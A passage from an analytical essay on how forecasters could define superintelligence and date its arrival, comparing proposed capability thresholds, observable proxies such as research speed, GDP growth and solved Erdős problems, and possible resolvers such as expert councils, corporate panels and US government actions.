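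The coverage rule is also inconsistent. Chojecki requires a coverage of at least 0.95 and a margin of at least 2 in every family, which would make the coverage exactly 1. He notices this and keeps the 0.95 "as a reminder". But later, in a proof about how superintelligence arises, he treats a 95% subset of the families as enough. With 20 families, a system that passed 19 would count as superintelligent under the proof's standard but not under the requirement to pass every family.

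The difference matters because luck affects every result. A system ahead of the experts by an average margin of 2.5 in each family would pass any one family about 69% of the time. If the 20 results were independent, it would pass all 20 less than once in 1,000 attempts. Even with an average margin of 4, it would fail at least one family more than a third of the time.

### What else AAI-5 requires

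Chojecki allows testers to replace the expert teams with the best existing automated system. With that substitution, if two companies built equally powerful systems, each far beyond any human, neither would qualify, because neither would be clearly ahead of the other. To avoid this, a resolver would have to require a human baseline.

AAI-5 also requires the system to score at least 0.9 for coordination, for how accurate and well calibrated its probabilities are, for how much good work it does per dollar, and, if it has a robot body, for physical action. It must regularly find and adopt new tools and revise itself in ways that demonstrably help. In at least 80% of the families, its gains from self-improvement must not be slowing, and in the rest they can slow only slightly.

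The last of these concerns how the system is changing, not what it can do. An AI that outperformed every expert team in every family, but had used up the easy ways to improve itself, would fail it. In Burtsev's model, every AI eventually uses these up as it nears the limit of the current research approach. Someone forecasting when superhuman ability will arrive would probably not want the question to stay unresolved for this reason.

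The remaining condition is that the system's composite score must have advanced by two steps since the system reached AAI-4. The composite is an average of ten abilities that falls to zero if any one of them scores zero. Chojecki gives an example in which each step divides the distance to a perfect score by about 2.7. A system that just met his AGI thresholds would have a composite of about 0.8, so in that example it would need about 0.97. He allows testers to set the top of each scale at the performance of an expert team. If they do, the composite can show that a system has nearly caught up with experts but not that it has surpassed them.

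Chojecki proves that a "baby AGI" at AAI-3 will reach AAI-5 in finite time under certain assumptions. One is that its margin over the experts keeps growing at some minimum rate until it passes the threshold, which is close to assuming the conclusion. This assumption also fails where the experts' scores are almost perfect, as in the example with 100 tasks.

The experiments he describes are synthetic and illustrate where present-day systems would fall on the scale. Using the definition for a forecast would require real expert teams and a real system to complete the same battery of tasks. He also requires the tasks and their scales to be fixed, so people would have to agree on those first.

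### Ten years of work by tens of thousands of experts

In a report published in June 2026 and revised in November, Genewein and colleagues also start from the top level of the Levels of AGI scale, but they compare AI with a large organisation instead of an individual human. They define ASI as a system that reliably outperforms hypothetical groups of tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend 10 years on a single problem with 2010 technology. The system must also work faster, "say by a factor of 10 or more", and it must meet both conditions on virtually all tasks that interest people.

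If "tens of thousands" means 20,000 experts, the group puts in 200,000 person-years. With 50,000 experts, it puts in 500,000. The AI has to do better within about one year. At the $200,000 per person-year used above to price METR's baselines, the smaller group would cost $40 billion for a single task.

They compare this to the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. Setting the bar this high avoids an argument about whether to compare an AI that runs as millions of copies with one person or with a crowd, because the bar is higher than either comparison would normally set. It also rules out a system that only just beats the best individual. Genewein and colleagues say that a system that matches but doesn't exceed human experts across a broad range of tasks would arguably be a form of superintelligence too, and they place it between their AGI and their ASI.

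Genewein and colleagues fix the date of the human group's technology to keep the human standard from rising, which is also why Metaculus compares AI with the people of 2021. Without a fixed date, people could in the extreme case match an ASI at any task by building an ASI and giving it the task. Genewein and colleagues judge that a group starting with 2010 technology couldn't do that within ten years. Metaculus and the AI Futures Project use later dates, 2021 and the "present day", so the people in their comparisons have better tools.

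Nobody could run the comparison, however, because experts can't forget what they have learned since 2010, and no real organisation of that size is as well coordinated as the hypothetical one. History is a partial substitute, because in some fields thousands of people worked on the same problem through the 2010s with tools that kept improving. If a system solved in a year a problem that such a field had failed to solve all decade, it would probably have beaten the group in the definition on that problem. But this works only for well-known problems that people tried and failed to solve. It provides no evidence about ordinary work, such as running a school, where people already succeed and the question is how much better a system could do.

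The speed condition is easier to check. A tester can time the AI and use an organisation's records to confirm whether a comparable project took ten years.

### Do people still add anything?

Genewein and colleagues also considered a definition they call "human obsolescence", under which a system is an ASI if it performs virtually the same alone as with a large group of people. They rejected it partly because it sets a higher bar. People might still improve the results of an AI that already far surpassed any human organisation. They also thought the definition would be misleading, because people would still have to use the ASI to produce work they find useful, even if they could add no thinking of their own.

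The rejected version would be easier for a resolver to test, though. Testers could have the system do a set of tasks alone and then with expert help, and compare the results, without reconstructing the technology of 2010 or hiring 20,000 people for a decade. Something similar has already happened in chess, where teams of people and programs could once beat the programs alone, but the programs are now so strong that a person's advice seldom helps.

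The comparison could still mislead. If the system already scored near the maximum on a test, people could add almost nothing and would look obsolete. A badly organised team might also add nothing to a system that a good team could improve. Researchers would also need to put a number on "virtually".

*Organizing Intelligence* (2026), an economic model of firms that employ people and AI, compares AI systems with organisations in a different way. The model gives each person a level of competence in various kinds of work and a level of skill at coordinating with others. It then considers the range of average levels that a firm could reach by hiring a mixture of people. An AI within this range is "minimal AGI", and an AI that dominates the whole range is superintelligent.

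A firm's average in any ability can't exceed the level of its best member. So if "dominates" means being better than every possible firm on every measure, the AI only has to beat the best person at each one. The definition would then set much the same standard as the top of the Levels of AGI scale, though it sounds like a higher bar than beating individuals. Like that scale, it doesn't specify how far ahead the AI must be. It would also need measures of competence and coordination that apply to both people and AI.

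### Intelligence on a continuous scale

Genewein and colleagues chose a loose threshold on purpose. They think of intelligence as a continuum, based on a measure that the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter devised in 2007. (Both worked on the new report.) The measure scores an agent by its average performance over all tasks that a computer could simulate, with more weight on the simpler ones:

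Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ. V is the reward the agent π can expect in that environment, and K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. An environment that needs 10 bits has a weight of 1/1,024, which is 1,024 times the weight of one that needs 20 bits.

A theoretical agent called AIXI gets the highest possible score on the scale. AGI and ASI are somewhere below it, and Genewein and colleagues argue that their exact positions don't need defining as long as there is a significant distance between them.

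Nobody can calculate the score, because there are infinitely many environments and no general method for calculating K. Confirming that a program is the shortest one that describes an environment requires knowing what every shorter program does, and no method can tell in every case whether a program will ever stop. Computers can't run AIXI for similar reasons, though they can approximate it.

A continuous scale is a weak reason for leaving a threshold vague. Doctors call a body temperature of 38°C a fever, and the law limits the alcohol in a driver's blood. These thresholds are somewhat arbitrary, but they are useful because people can measure temperature and blood alcohol. Nobody can measure where a system falls on the Legg–Hutter scale, so any threshold on it would be meaningless in practice. Genewein and colleagues wanted to discuss how AI might get from AGI to ASI, which requires only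 a rough idea of ASI, but a forecast with a date needs a more precise one.

An average would also fit their own definition poorly. Their ASI has to excel at virtually everything, but a system could raise its average by improving in many environments while remaining very bad at teaching children. They acknowledge that real systems may have jagged abilities even though the measure is smooth. They also suggest limiting the tasks to those of "current and future human interest". This would bring the measure closer to what people mean by intelligence, but an observer can't list the interests of future people.

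The table sets the four proposals side by side, with the two general milestones of the AI Futures Project on separate rows.

| Proposal | Baseline | Margin | Breadth | Resources allowed | Can an observer check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels of AGI, level 5 | Every human | None | Most non-physical tasks, with the list and the share left open | Undecided whether people may use AI tools | Task by task where there are known champions, but not overall |
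| AI Futures Project, TED-AI | Top human experts | None | 95% of US remote jobs | A large technology company's resources and three months to prepare | Partly, by trying the system in a sample of jobs |
| AI Futures Project, ASI | The best human and the median of a fixed population | Twice the gap between those two | 95% of US remote jobs | The same as for TED-AI | No. The threshold is beyond any human data |
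| Chojecki, AAI-5 | Teams of experts, or the best automated system | At least 2 standard errors, however small the lead | Every family of tasks, or 95% of them | The same constraints for the system and the experts | Yes, if someone builds the battery, but a pass doesn't show a large lead |
| Genewein and colleagues, ASI | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts working for 10 years | Reliably better and about 10 times faster | Virtually all tasks of human interest | 2010 technology for the experts; the AI may run as millions of copies | Only the speed, and a few problems that large fields failed to solve |

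## What observable events could stand in for the threshold?

Nobody can yet apply the proposed definitions of superintelligence, so a forecaster might replace the capability with a proxy, an event or quantity that people can observe and date. A good proxy should appear only if superintelligence exists, or it will give a false alarm. It should also always follow superintelligence, or whoever resolves the forecast might wait forever. And it should follow soon, since a date that only becomes clear ten years later is of little use.

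### A doubling of research speed

If AI takes over more of the work of improving AI, progress should speed up. Anthropic's safety policy includes a threshold for this speedup, which a model reaches when AI has doubled the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company reports on the threshold in each new model's system card, a document about the model's abilities and risks.

Anthropic measures the pace of progress with an index that puts models on a single scale of capability. According to thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a five-point gain on this index roughly doubles a model's chance of success at a task. (He presumably means the odds, since an 80% chance can't double.) Anthropic then measures how fast scores rise over time. If they rose by 16 points a year before some date and 30 points a year after it, progress would be about 1.88 times as fast (30/16).

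The card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November 2026, estimates 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28. When Anthropic refitted the trend 100 times, 32 of the results were 2 or more. The card also reports that a change of slope now fits the scores better than a one-time jump, which was Anthropic's earlier explanation. The difference matters because a one-time jump doesn't make later progress faster. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (May 2026) warned that an earlier Mythos model was a single data point, and that an unusually large increase in training compute might explain it.

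A steeper slope doesn't show that AI caused the change, because a company can also speed up by buying more chips. Anthropic has other evidence about AI's contribution, but it is weak. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers each produced eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026, and says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In a poll of 130 research staff, the median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. METR (2026) reviewed a survey in an earlier Anthropic report and thought its results were little evidence of the level of risk, partly because the sample was small and such questions are hard to answer accurately.

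Even if staff worked four times as fast, AI progress would speed up by less than that, because experiments also need computing power. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* considers a speed-up of that size very unlikely, and guesses that it would make progress 1.75 times as fast. If we assume progress rises as a fixed power of the speed of labour, that power is about 0.4 (4^0.4 is 1.74), and doubling the pace of progress would require people to work about 5.7 times as fast (2^(1/0.4)).

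An outside resolver would have trouble checking any of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. METR found overall that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but said publishing the details could show other companies how to go faster.

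Anthropic's own statements changed quickly during the autumn:

| Date in 2026 | Document | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 | The model's ability to speed up research is in line with current trends |
| 22 September | Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 | Internal measures don't show a sustained doubling attributable to AI |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | The model doesn't meet the threshold, but this is uncertain |
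| 10 November | Amended prospectus for Anthropic's share sale | The company has met the threshold, based on the models it expects to build |

Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, points out that the last two statements are compatible, since the card judges only Mythos 5.2 while the prospectus looks ahead to future research. Anthropic's policy applies when the company observes or expects the acceleration. A forecasting question about when Anthropic would meet its threshold could therefore have resolved on 10 November because of models that didn't exist yet. thezvi thinks the released model has met the threshold too, since the confidence interval includes 2.

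Whichever date is right, this proxy came too early. METR thinks it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 can fully automate AI research at Anthropic, so the model is probably far from surpassing people in virtually every field. A higher multiple, such as ten, would take longer to reach, but it would still measure only one field. If a chip shortage kept research slow, research might also reach that multiple only after superintelligence arrived, or never. The measurement can also lag. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that it has sometimes noticed a significant acceleration only after it happened.

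Research speed is more useful as a warning than as the criterion for settling a forecast. Sarma and colleagues suggest that governments should revise plans that assume long timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50% of AI research. A false alarm then leads only to an early review of the plans, but in a forecasting question it would produce the wrong answer.

### Economic growth

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast existential and other catastrophic risks. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI timeline results with the institute, reports that one question was whether, by 2100, world real GDP in any year would exceed 115% of the highest GDP in any earlier full year. A follow-up survey used the same condition to define "transformative AI", a term that usually means AI with an impact as great as the Industrial Revolution's. Comparing GDP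 with its previous peak prevents a recovery from counting as a boom. If GDP fell by 20% and then grew by 20%, it would still be 4% below that peak.

Forecasters seem not to have expected AGI to make the economy grow by 15% in a year. In the follow-up survey, the median superforecaster gave a 13% chance of AGI by 2070 but only a 3.8% chance of transformative AI by then. The experts gave 25% and 16%. The survey defined AGI as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or change the world just as profoundly. That isn't superintelligence, but if many forecasters think the economy could absorb that much AI without growing by 15% in a year, superintelligence might also fail to push growth that high.

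For example, suppose a superintelligence arrives in January 2030 and can make remote work ten times as productive. Suppose also that remote work accounts for a third of the world economy and that people keep spending the same share of their income on it. Once companies everywhere use the AI, output will be 10^(1/3), or about 2.15, times what it would otherwise have been. If companies adopt the AI at a steady pace and the economy would have grown by 3% a year without it, annual growth during adoption depends on how many years adoption takes.

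| Years to adopt | Growth from AI alone | Total growth per year | Above 15%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29% | 33% | Yes |
| 5 | 17% | 20% | Yes |
| 7 | 12% | Just under 15% | No |
| 10 | 8% | 11% | No |

The capability is the same in every row, but if adoption takes seven years or longer, the 15% question never resolves to yes. With faster adoption it would resolve to yes, but late. If companies spent two years testing the system and negotiating with regulators, and then took five years to adopt it, growth would first pass 15% in 2032. Statisticians would publish the world total in 2033, more than three years after the superintelligence arrived, and might revise it. A superintelligence that its developer kept in a laboratory would barely affect GDP.

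A threshold of 15% annual GDP growth is much less likely to cause a false alarm if it applies to the whole world rather than a single country. World GDP has been growing by only about 3% a year, while Guyana's economy grew by more than 60% in 2022 because of new oil fields. But even 15% world growth might not require superintelligence if billions of copies of an AI no better than an ordinary worker, along with enough robots, could do most jobs.

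### The share of jobs automated

The AI Futures Project's condition on remote jobs concerns what a system could do, which only a trial would show. A resolver could instead wait until AI had actually taken over 95% of American remote jobs, which is easier to observe. But automated jobs are hard to count. If AI takes over 80% of each person's work in an insurance office with 100 claims handlers, and the company keeps 20 people to do the rest, headcount falls by 80%, but the occupation still exists and no single person's job is fully automated. Employment statistics would include the lost jobs but would not show whether AI, a recession or a move overseas had caused the losses.

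This proxy, the share of remote jobs automated, could be wrong in either direction. Companies could automate almost all remote jobs with systems that were only as good as their staff but much cheaper, which would be AGI by many definitions but not superintelligence. A superintelligence might also exist for years while the law still required a human to sign an audit or a prescription, or while patients preferred human therapists. The share of jobs automated would depend on the law and people's trust in AI, as well as on what AI can do.

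### Unsolved problems in mathematics

Counting long-unsolved problems avoids most of the delay, because a system that can write computer-checkable proofs can produce a dated, reliable result in hours or days. Epoch's set of 68 Erdős problems is the best-controlled example. Models work on them without human guidance or internet access. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) explains that a solution to any of them would be worthy of a high-level journal if a person produced it.

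This level of control is unusual. Announcements of AI mathematics tend to leave out the failures, as OpenAI's 722 manuscripts did. Adamczewski and Bloom, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, add that it is often unclear how much people helped. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), but Epoch's public list counts solutions from anyone, with or without AI, and many came from OpenAI's October release. In the benchmark run itself, the best model had solved two.

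Counting also treats easy and hard problems alike. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts, once for $47. It solved problem 1, which Erdős posed in 1931, in two of four attempts, for $405 and $1,384. Epoch's researchers tried another 56 problems two to five times each, 172 attempts in all, without solving any. Seven of the problems concern Sidon sets (sets of numbers in which no two pairs have the same sum), and Adamczewski and Bloom say a single insight might conceivably solve all seven, though they would find that surprising. Epoch AI sorts another set of open problems into tiers of significance, relying on mathematicians' opinions, according to its *About FrontierMath*. Weighting the problems would make the count fairer but also more dependent on opinion.

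The set also becomes less useful as AI solves it. Once a solution is public, later models may learn it in training, so testers have to remove that problem before comparing them. A model trained on material from after October could be tested fairly on at most 51 problems, and those are probably harder on average than the 17 removed. Suppose a forecaster set the threshold at one system solving 34 problems, half the original set. Once other systems and people had solved 35, only 33 would be left, and no new system could reach the threshold, however capable it was.

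Requiring all 68 instead could make the threshold impossible for any intelligence to reach. Adamczewski and Bloom note that a conjecture could be impossible either to prove or to disprove from the axioms that Lean uses, and one such conjecture among the 68 would rule out a perfect score.

A higher score might not mean better mathematics either, because models also have to write their proofs in Lean. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that its new model took 30 hours to translate the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check. If this is accurate, models may soon solve more of Epoch's problems within the $300 budget even if their mathematical ideas are no better.

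The count can also give a false alarm because a system could solve dozens of these problems and still be poor at surgery or teaching. It also doesn't measure the ability to find good questions, which Adamczewski and Bloom consider the harder part of much of mathematics. I think one system solving half the set on its own would be strong evidence of superhuman ability in mathematics, but little evidence about its ability in Bostrom's other fields.

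### Rediscovering what people already know

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has suggested training a model only on material from before 1911 and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The examiners would already know that the problem is solvable and what the answer is, which isn't true of the Erdős set.

The model would be difficult to train. A single modern preface in a scanned book could reveal the answer, so somebody would have to check the date of every text. There is also far less writing from before 1911 than modern models use, so the model might fail only because it had too little training text. Testers could also include a hint in the question. If they ask for a theory in which gravity comes from the curvature of space and time, they have supplied Einstein's main idea.

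If a system that knew nothing after 1911 came up with general relativity, it would show that its training method can produce a system capable of a great discovery. But it wouldn't be the system whose superintelligence was in dispute. A person also discovered general relativity, so passing this test wouldn't require a system to exceed the best human. A system could also pass without being superhuman at anything else. And a superintelligence might never take the test, because its developer might not pay to train a second version on old books.

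Tests can avoid the need for old data by using problems that people have solved but not published. First Proof's contributors set questions from their own research and kept their short proofs off the internet, so a model couldn't have learned the answers. Adamczewski and Bloom report that in the second round, at least one of four AI systems received a passing grade on 7 of the 10 problems. Thirty referees reviewed the 39 submissions by hand, and each new system's submissions would need the same review.

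### Thompson's list of 50 achievements

A checklist might be less narrow because it can include many kinds of achievement. Thompson (2024), in *Alan's ASI checklist (first 50)*, defines ASI as a system more intelligent than the most gifted human minds and lists 50 things he looks forward to from it. They range from a major new mathematical proof to faster-than-light travel, and his page showed 0% complete in January 2025. He says the list isn't exhaustive and calls the items his favourites, so he may not have meant it as a strict test.

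The items vary widely in difficulty. People have already added elements to the periodic table and invented new tools without AI, and a government could introduce a universal basic income without it. But known physics doesn't allow faster-than-light travel, so a perfect score may be impossible. Another item requires people with brain implants to have an IQ above 1,000. On a scale with an average of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, that is more than 60 standard deviations above average, which no test could measure.

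Ten of the items specify a number of people, machines, operations or dollars, so anyone could check them. Others require someone to judge what counts as a "major" conjecture or when environmental problems are "resolved". Thompson chose the items and maintains the list, and he names no outside judge or rule for settling disputes. The Riemann Hypothesis proof would probably satisfy the item about a major conjecture, but someone could still object that a person worked with the AI. The list often doesn't say how much of an achievement has to be the AI's own work.

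A partial score is hard to interpret because the list has no pass mark. Several items are also stages of the same achievement. For instance, an AI-run company worth $1 trillion must already have passed $1 billion, so it earns two ticks. A score of 25 ticks could mean that AI had made most of the listed scientific discoveries, or that it had made few of them but robots and brain implants had spread widely. The achievements could also belong to dozens of systems, none of them superintelligent.

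Many items on the list depend on what people do with AI, such as whether they abolish borders or let AI govern a country. Thompson expects such changes to take time for reasons other than technology. A resolver who required most of the list might therefore still be waiting for voters to act long after a superintelligence had arrived.

### Training compute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft international agreement in 2025 that would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require monitoring of runs above 10^22. MIRI fears that once a superintelligence exists it will be too late to act. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, but the number of operations is known in advance.

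An inspector only needs to know the number of chips, their speed and how long they run. For example, 1,000 chips that can each do 10^15 operations a second, running at 40% of capacity, do a total of 4 × 10^17 operations a second. They would reach MIRI's limit in 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days.

MIRI's limit is deliberately low, because a treaty to prevent superintelligence has to stop developers well before they get there. A forecaster needs a threshold that developers reach at about the same time as the capability. By outside estimates, training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 operations, 20 times the limit, so using the limit as a test for superintelligence would mean that it arrived by 2023, which MIRI doesn't claim.

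Raising the limit wouldn't fix this, because better methods reduce the compute that a given capability needs. If the requirement fell by a factor of three each year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^24 in a little over four years. A superintelligence could eventually come from a training run below any fixed limit. The draft treaty has the same problem, and it also restricts research into more efficient training.

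### Which proxies come too early, and which too late?

| Proxy | Can people observe it? | Can it happen without superintelligence? | Can superintelligence exist without it? | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI research doubles in speed | Mostly insiders | Yes. Anthropic says it has met its threshold | Yes, if chips limit research | Years early, if takeoff is slow |
| World GDP grows by 15% in a year | Yes, the following year | Possibly, with cheap human-level AI | Yes, if adoption is slow | Years late, or never |
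| AI takes over 95% of remote jobs | Partly. The cause is hard to show | Yes, with cheap human-level AI | Yes, if laws or customers require people | Early or late |
| One system solves half the Erdős set | Yes, within days | Yes, with a system that excels only at mathematics | Yes, if others solve the problems first | Probably early |
| A model rediscovers general relativity | Yes, if someone trains the model | Yes | Yes, if nobody runs the test | Probably early |
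| Most of Thompson's list | Partly. Many items need a judge | Yes, for many items | Yes. Many items depend on politics | Probably late |
| Training run above 10^24 operations | Yes, in advance | Yes, several years ago | Yes, with more efficient training | Far too early |

The early proxies measure either one field or the resources that go into AI, and raising their cutoffs delays them without making them broader. The late proxies depend on how people respond to AI, and that response is slow for reasons unrelated to AI's intelligence. Lowering their cutoffs makes them easier for AI short of superintelligence to reach. If the cutoff in the GDP example were 8% growth, the case with the slowest adoption would meet it, but so might a boom driven by human-level AI.

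A forecaster could still combine the two kinds of event to narrow down the date. If one system had solved half the Erdős set by 2028 and world growth passed 15% in 2034, superintelligence probably arrived between the two. But that six-year range is longer than most of the takeoffs in Lifland's forecast, and forecasters would not know the later date until 2035.

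## Who would decide that superintelligence has arrived?

Even with a good proxy, someone has to look at the evidence and announce a date. Who does this matters most when experts are almost evenly divided. Suppose 45% of AI researchers believe that superintelligence exists. A panel of nine researchers picked at random would have a 38% chance of ruling by majority vote that it has arrived, against the view of most researchers. If the organiser picked the nine at random from a circle in which 60% believe it, the chance would be 73%.

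The table compares six possible resolvers.

| Resolver | Who appoints it | What evidence it sees | How it could err |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platform administrators | The platform | The question's wording and public reports | By applying flawed wording literally, or by annulling a question that had an answer |
| Media consensus | Nobody | Announcements, demonstrations and other coverage | By following changes in how people use the word |
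| A poll of a site's users | The voters choose themselves | Whatever each voter has read | By tracking mood, or the bets that voters hold |
| A standing expert council | The organisation that runs it | Public results, and anything developers agree to show | By sharing one school's assumptions, or by running out of money first |
| A panel under a contract | The companies that sign | Possibly confidential data | By ruling only when a party asks |
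| A government | Politicians | Possibly everything, if the law compels developers | By serving a policy, or by keeping its finding secret |

### Authors, administrators and a standing council

Metaculus' weak AGI question lets its author choose both of the experts who settle disputes with him, so he needs only one of his own appointees to agree. The question is still open, so this procedure hasn't decided it. The superintelligence question relies on media and historical consensus instead, which leaves Metaculus' administrators to judge whether a consensus exists. They have resolved many questions and, unlike an author, usually have no theory about AI to defend, but they can see only public information.

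Parallel Forecast, a small forecasting company, tried to supply independent judges through its AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of researchers who offered to resolve questions for any forecasting project. A project's organizers would fill in the *AI Forecasting Resolution Council Request* and learn within a week whether the council could take the question.

Parallel asked members to pledge publicly to answer on a date fixed in advance, then attend a meeting and vote. It expected a batch of questions roughly every quarter, and estimated an hour to evaluate the questions, two hours to settle the answers and two to six hours of overhead. Members would receive a symbolic honorarium and would not have to give reasons for their votes.

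Five to nine hours is enough to decide whether a published benchmark result meets a criterion, but not to try a system in a sample of occupations, so the council would have had to rely on other people's tests to rule on superintelligence. The fixed date is useful because members can't keep postponing an awkward ruling. Voting without giving reasons is a weakness. If a council split five to four, nobody could tell whether its members disagreed about what the system could do or about what "superintelligence" meant.

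A council also changes what people are forecasting, because a forecaster who knows its members can study their past opinions instead of the technology. This does little harm when the event is easier to predict than the judges' decision, as with a benchmark score, but superintelligence is so vague a term that the judges' decision may be easier to predict. No ruling by Parallel's council on AGI or superintelligence appears to be public, and Metaculus' questions on both rely on other judges.

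### The panel that was to verify AGI

The nearest real precedent is a contract between OpenAI and Microsoft, its main cloud partner and a major shareholder. In 2019 OpenAI planned to license only its "pre-AGI" technologies, with Microsoft as its preferred partner, so the two companies needed a way to tell when AGI had arrived. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, by the software developer Willison (2026), traces their attempts. OpenAI's charter describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work, but it doesn't list that work or provide a test. According to documents that the news site The Information described in December 2024, the companies' 2023 agreement defined AGI by profit instead. AGI would exist once OpenAI's systems were able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100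 billion.

Accountants can count profits, but this condition concerned the ability to generate them, which has to be predicted. Profit also depends on competition. If three companies with equally capable systems undercut one another's prices, perhaps none would ever look able to earn $100 billion, while a company with less capable AI and no rivals might.

In October 2025 OpenAI announced that if it declared it had reached AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the claim. Microsoft had exclusive rights to OpenAI's technology until AGI, and kept its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI therefore stood to gain from declaring AGI early. Windows Central mentions earlier claims that OpenAI was planning to do so, based on an AI coding agent. Whether or not those claims were true, the panel protected Microsoft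 against an early declaration.

The panel would have worked less well for superintelligence, because it could act only after OpenAI had made a declaration. A company will make a declaration it gains from, but it has a reason to stay quiet if its system might bring in inspectors or a government takeover. If it stayed quiet, a panel with no power to start its own inquiry would never meet.

In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft said that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding on it were unchanged. On 27 April they announced new terms, which no longer depend on AGI. OpenAI will keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Microsoft keeps a licence through 2032 that is no longer exclusive (OpenAI, 2026). Microsoft published the same terms. OpenAI's announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel, but Willison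 and the analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) both infer that the clause has ended.

The panel seems to have had no declaration to verify in those six months, and neither company appears to have named its members. The companies had other reasons to renegotiate, since OpenAI also won the right to sell its products through any cloud provider. Still, OpenAI presents the change as a gain in certainty. The two companies ended up preferring fixed dates even though they had a shared definition of AGI, expert lawyers and billions of dollars at stake.

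### What the US government means by the word

In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced U.S. Congress' *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), which contains a legal definition of "artificial superintelligence". An AI has to have three characteristics, or be easy to modify so that it has them:

- It can operate autonomously and effectively for long stretches in open-ended environments, in pursuit of broad objectives.
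- It can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across most domains or tasks".
- It could potentially change or improve itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control.

The second condition doesn't specify which humans a system is compared with or require it to surpass them by any margin. A system that only equalled people at most tasks would satisfy it, though most forecasters would call that system AGI. The third condition is about danger, so an AI far beyond any human but unable to alter itself wouldn't count as superintelligent under the bill. The words "potentially" and "plausibly" would also let a cautious official and a relaxed one reach opposite verdicts on the same system.

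The senators' bill doesn't name anyone to decide that superintelligence has arrived. The Department of Energy would test AI systems trained with more than 10^26 operations and help Congress determine their potential to reach superintelligence. It would also draft options for the government, possibly including nationalisation, in case superintelligence "seems likely to arise". Nothing in the bill takes effect on the day superintelligence arrives, so a false alarm would lead to little more than a report. The loose definition is therefore tolerable for the bill's purpose, but a forecaster couldn't use it.

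A June 2026 copy of Legisletter's bill-tracking page, *S. 2938*, lists no action after the bill's referral to committee. Unless it passes first, the bill will lapse when the new Congress meets in January 2027. Legislators are also working on AI without using the word "superintelligence". *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Representative Lori Trahan is reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, and may add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. An auditor can investigate that activity without deciding how intelligent the resulting models are.

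On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains that the two terms have the same legal meaning for now. The existing definition covers systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals that people set, which would probably include a spam filter. Trump explained his choice at the signing by calling super "the best word of all", according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the order announces the "Era of Super Intelligence" in its title, so a resolver who relied on official statements could date the arrival to 29 September 2026.

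The order may lead to a real definition. It gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until late November, to propose one for legislation, which only Congress could pass. It doesn't require him to publish the proposal, and no public version seems to have appeared. Meanwhile, Trump has said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, will soon make the term mandatory. Neither the commission nor the White House immediately gave details, and a binding rule could face a free-speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026).

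The renaming weakens two methods forecasting platforms use. Metaculus accepts a credible statement from a developer as proof of weak AGI, but a similar rule for superintelligence would be useless if every company had to call its products "super intelligence". Media consensus would also become less reliable, because a count of newspapers using the word would include stories about the tax treatment of data centres as well as reports of a breakthrough. A resolver would have to ignore the word and look for sources reporting that a system meets the question's definition.

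On the same day as the order, Trump and six technology executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* describes it as one page long and not legally enforceable. The companies commit to controls on their models, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor and oversight by a board committee. These duties apply to "frontier models", the most advanced ones, so nobody has to decide whether a model is superintelligent.

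The accord's auditors will examine whether safeguards work, which is different from measuring ability. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord sets up no common government-appointed auditor and no single testing method. Auditors at two companies might therefore have no way to compare their findings. Trump has also talked of a ten-member AI safety committee, without naming members or explaining how it would work.

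### Systems that outsiders can't test

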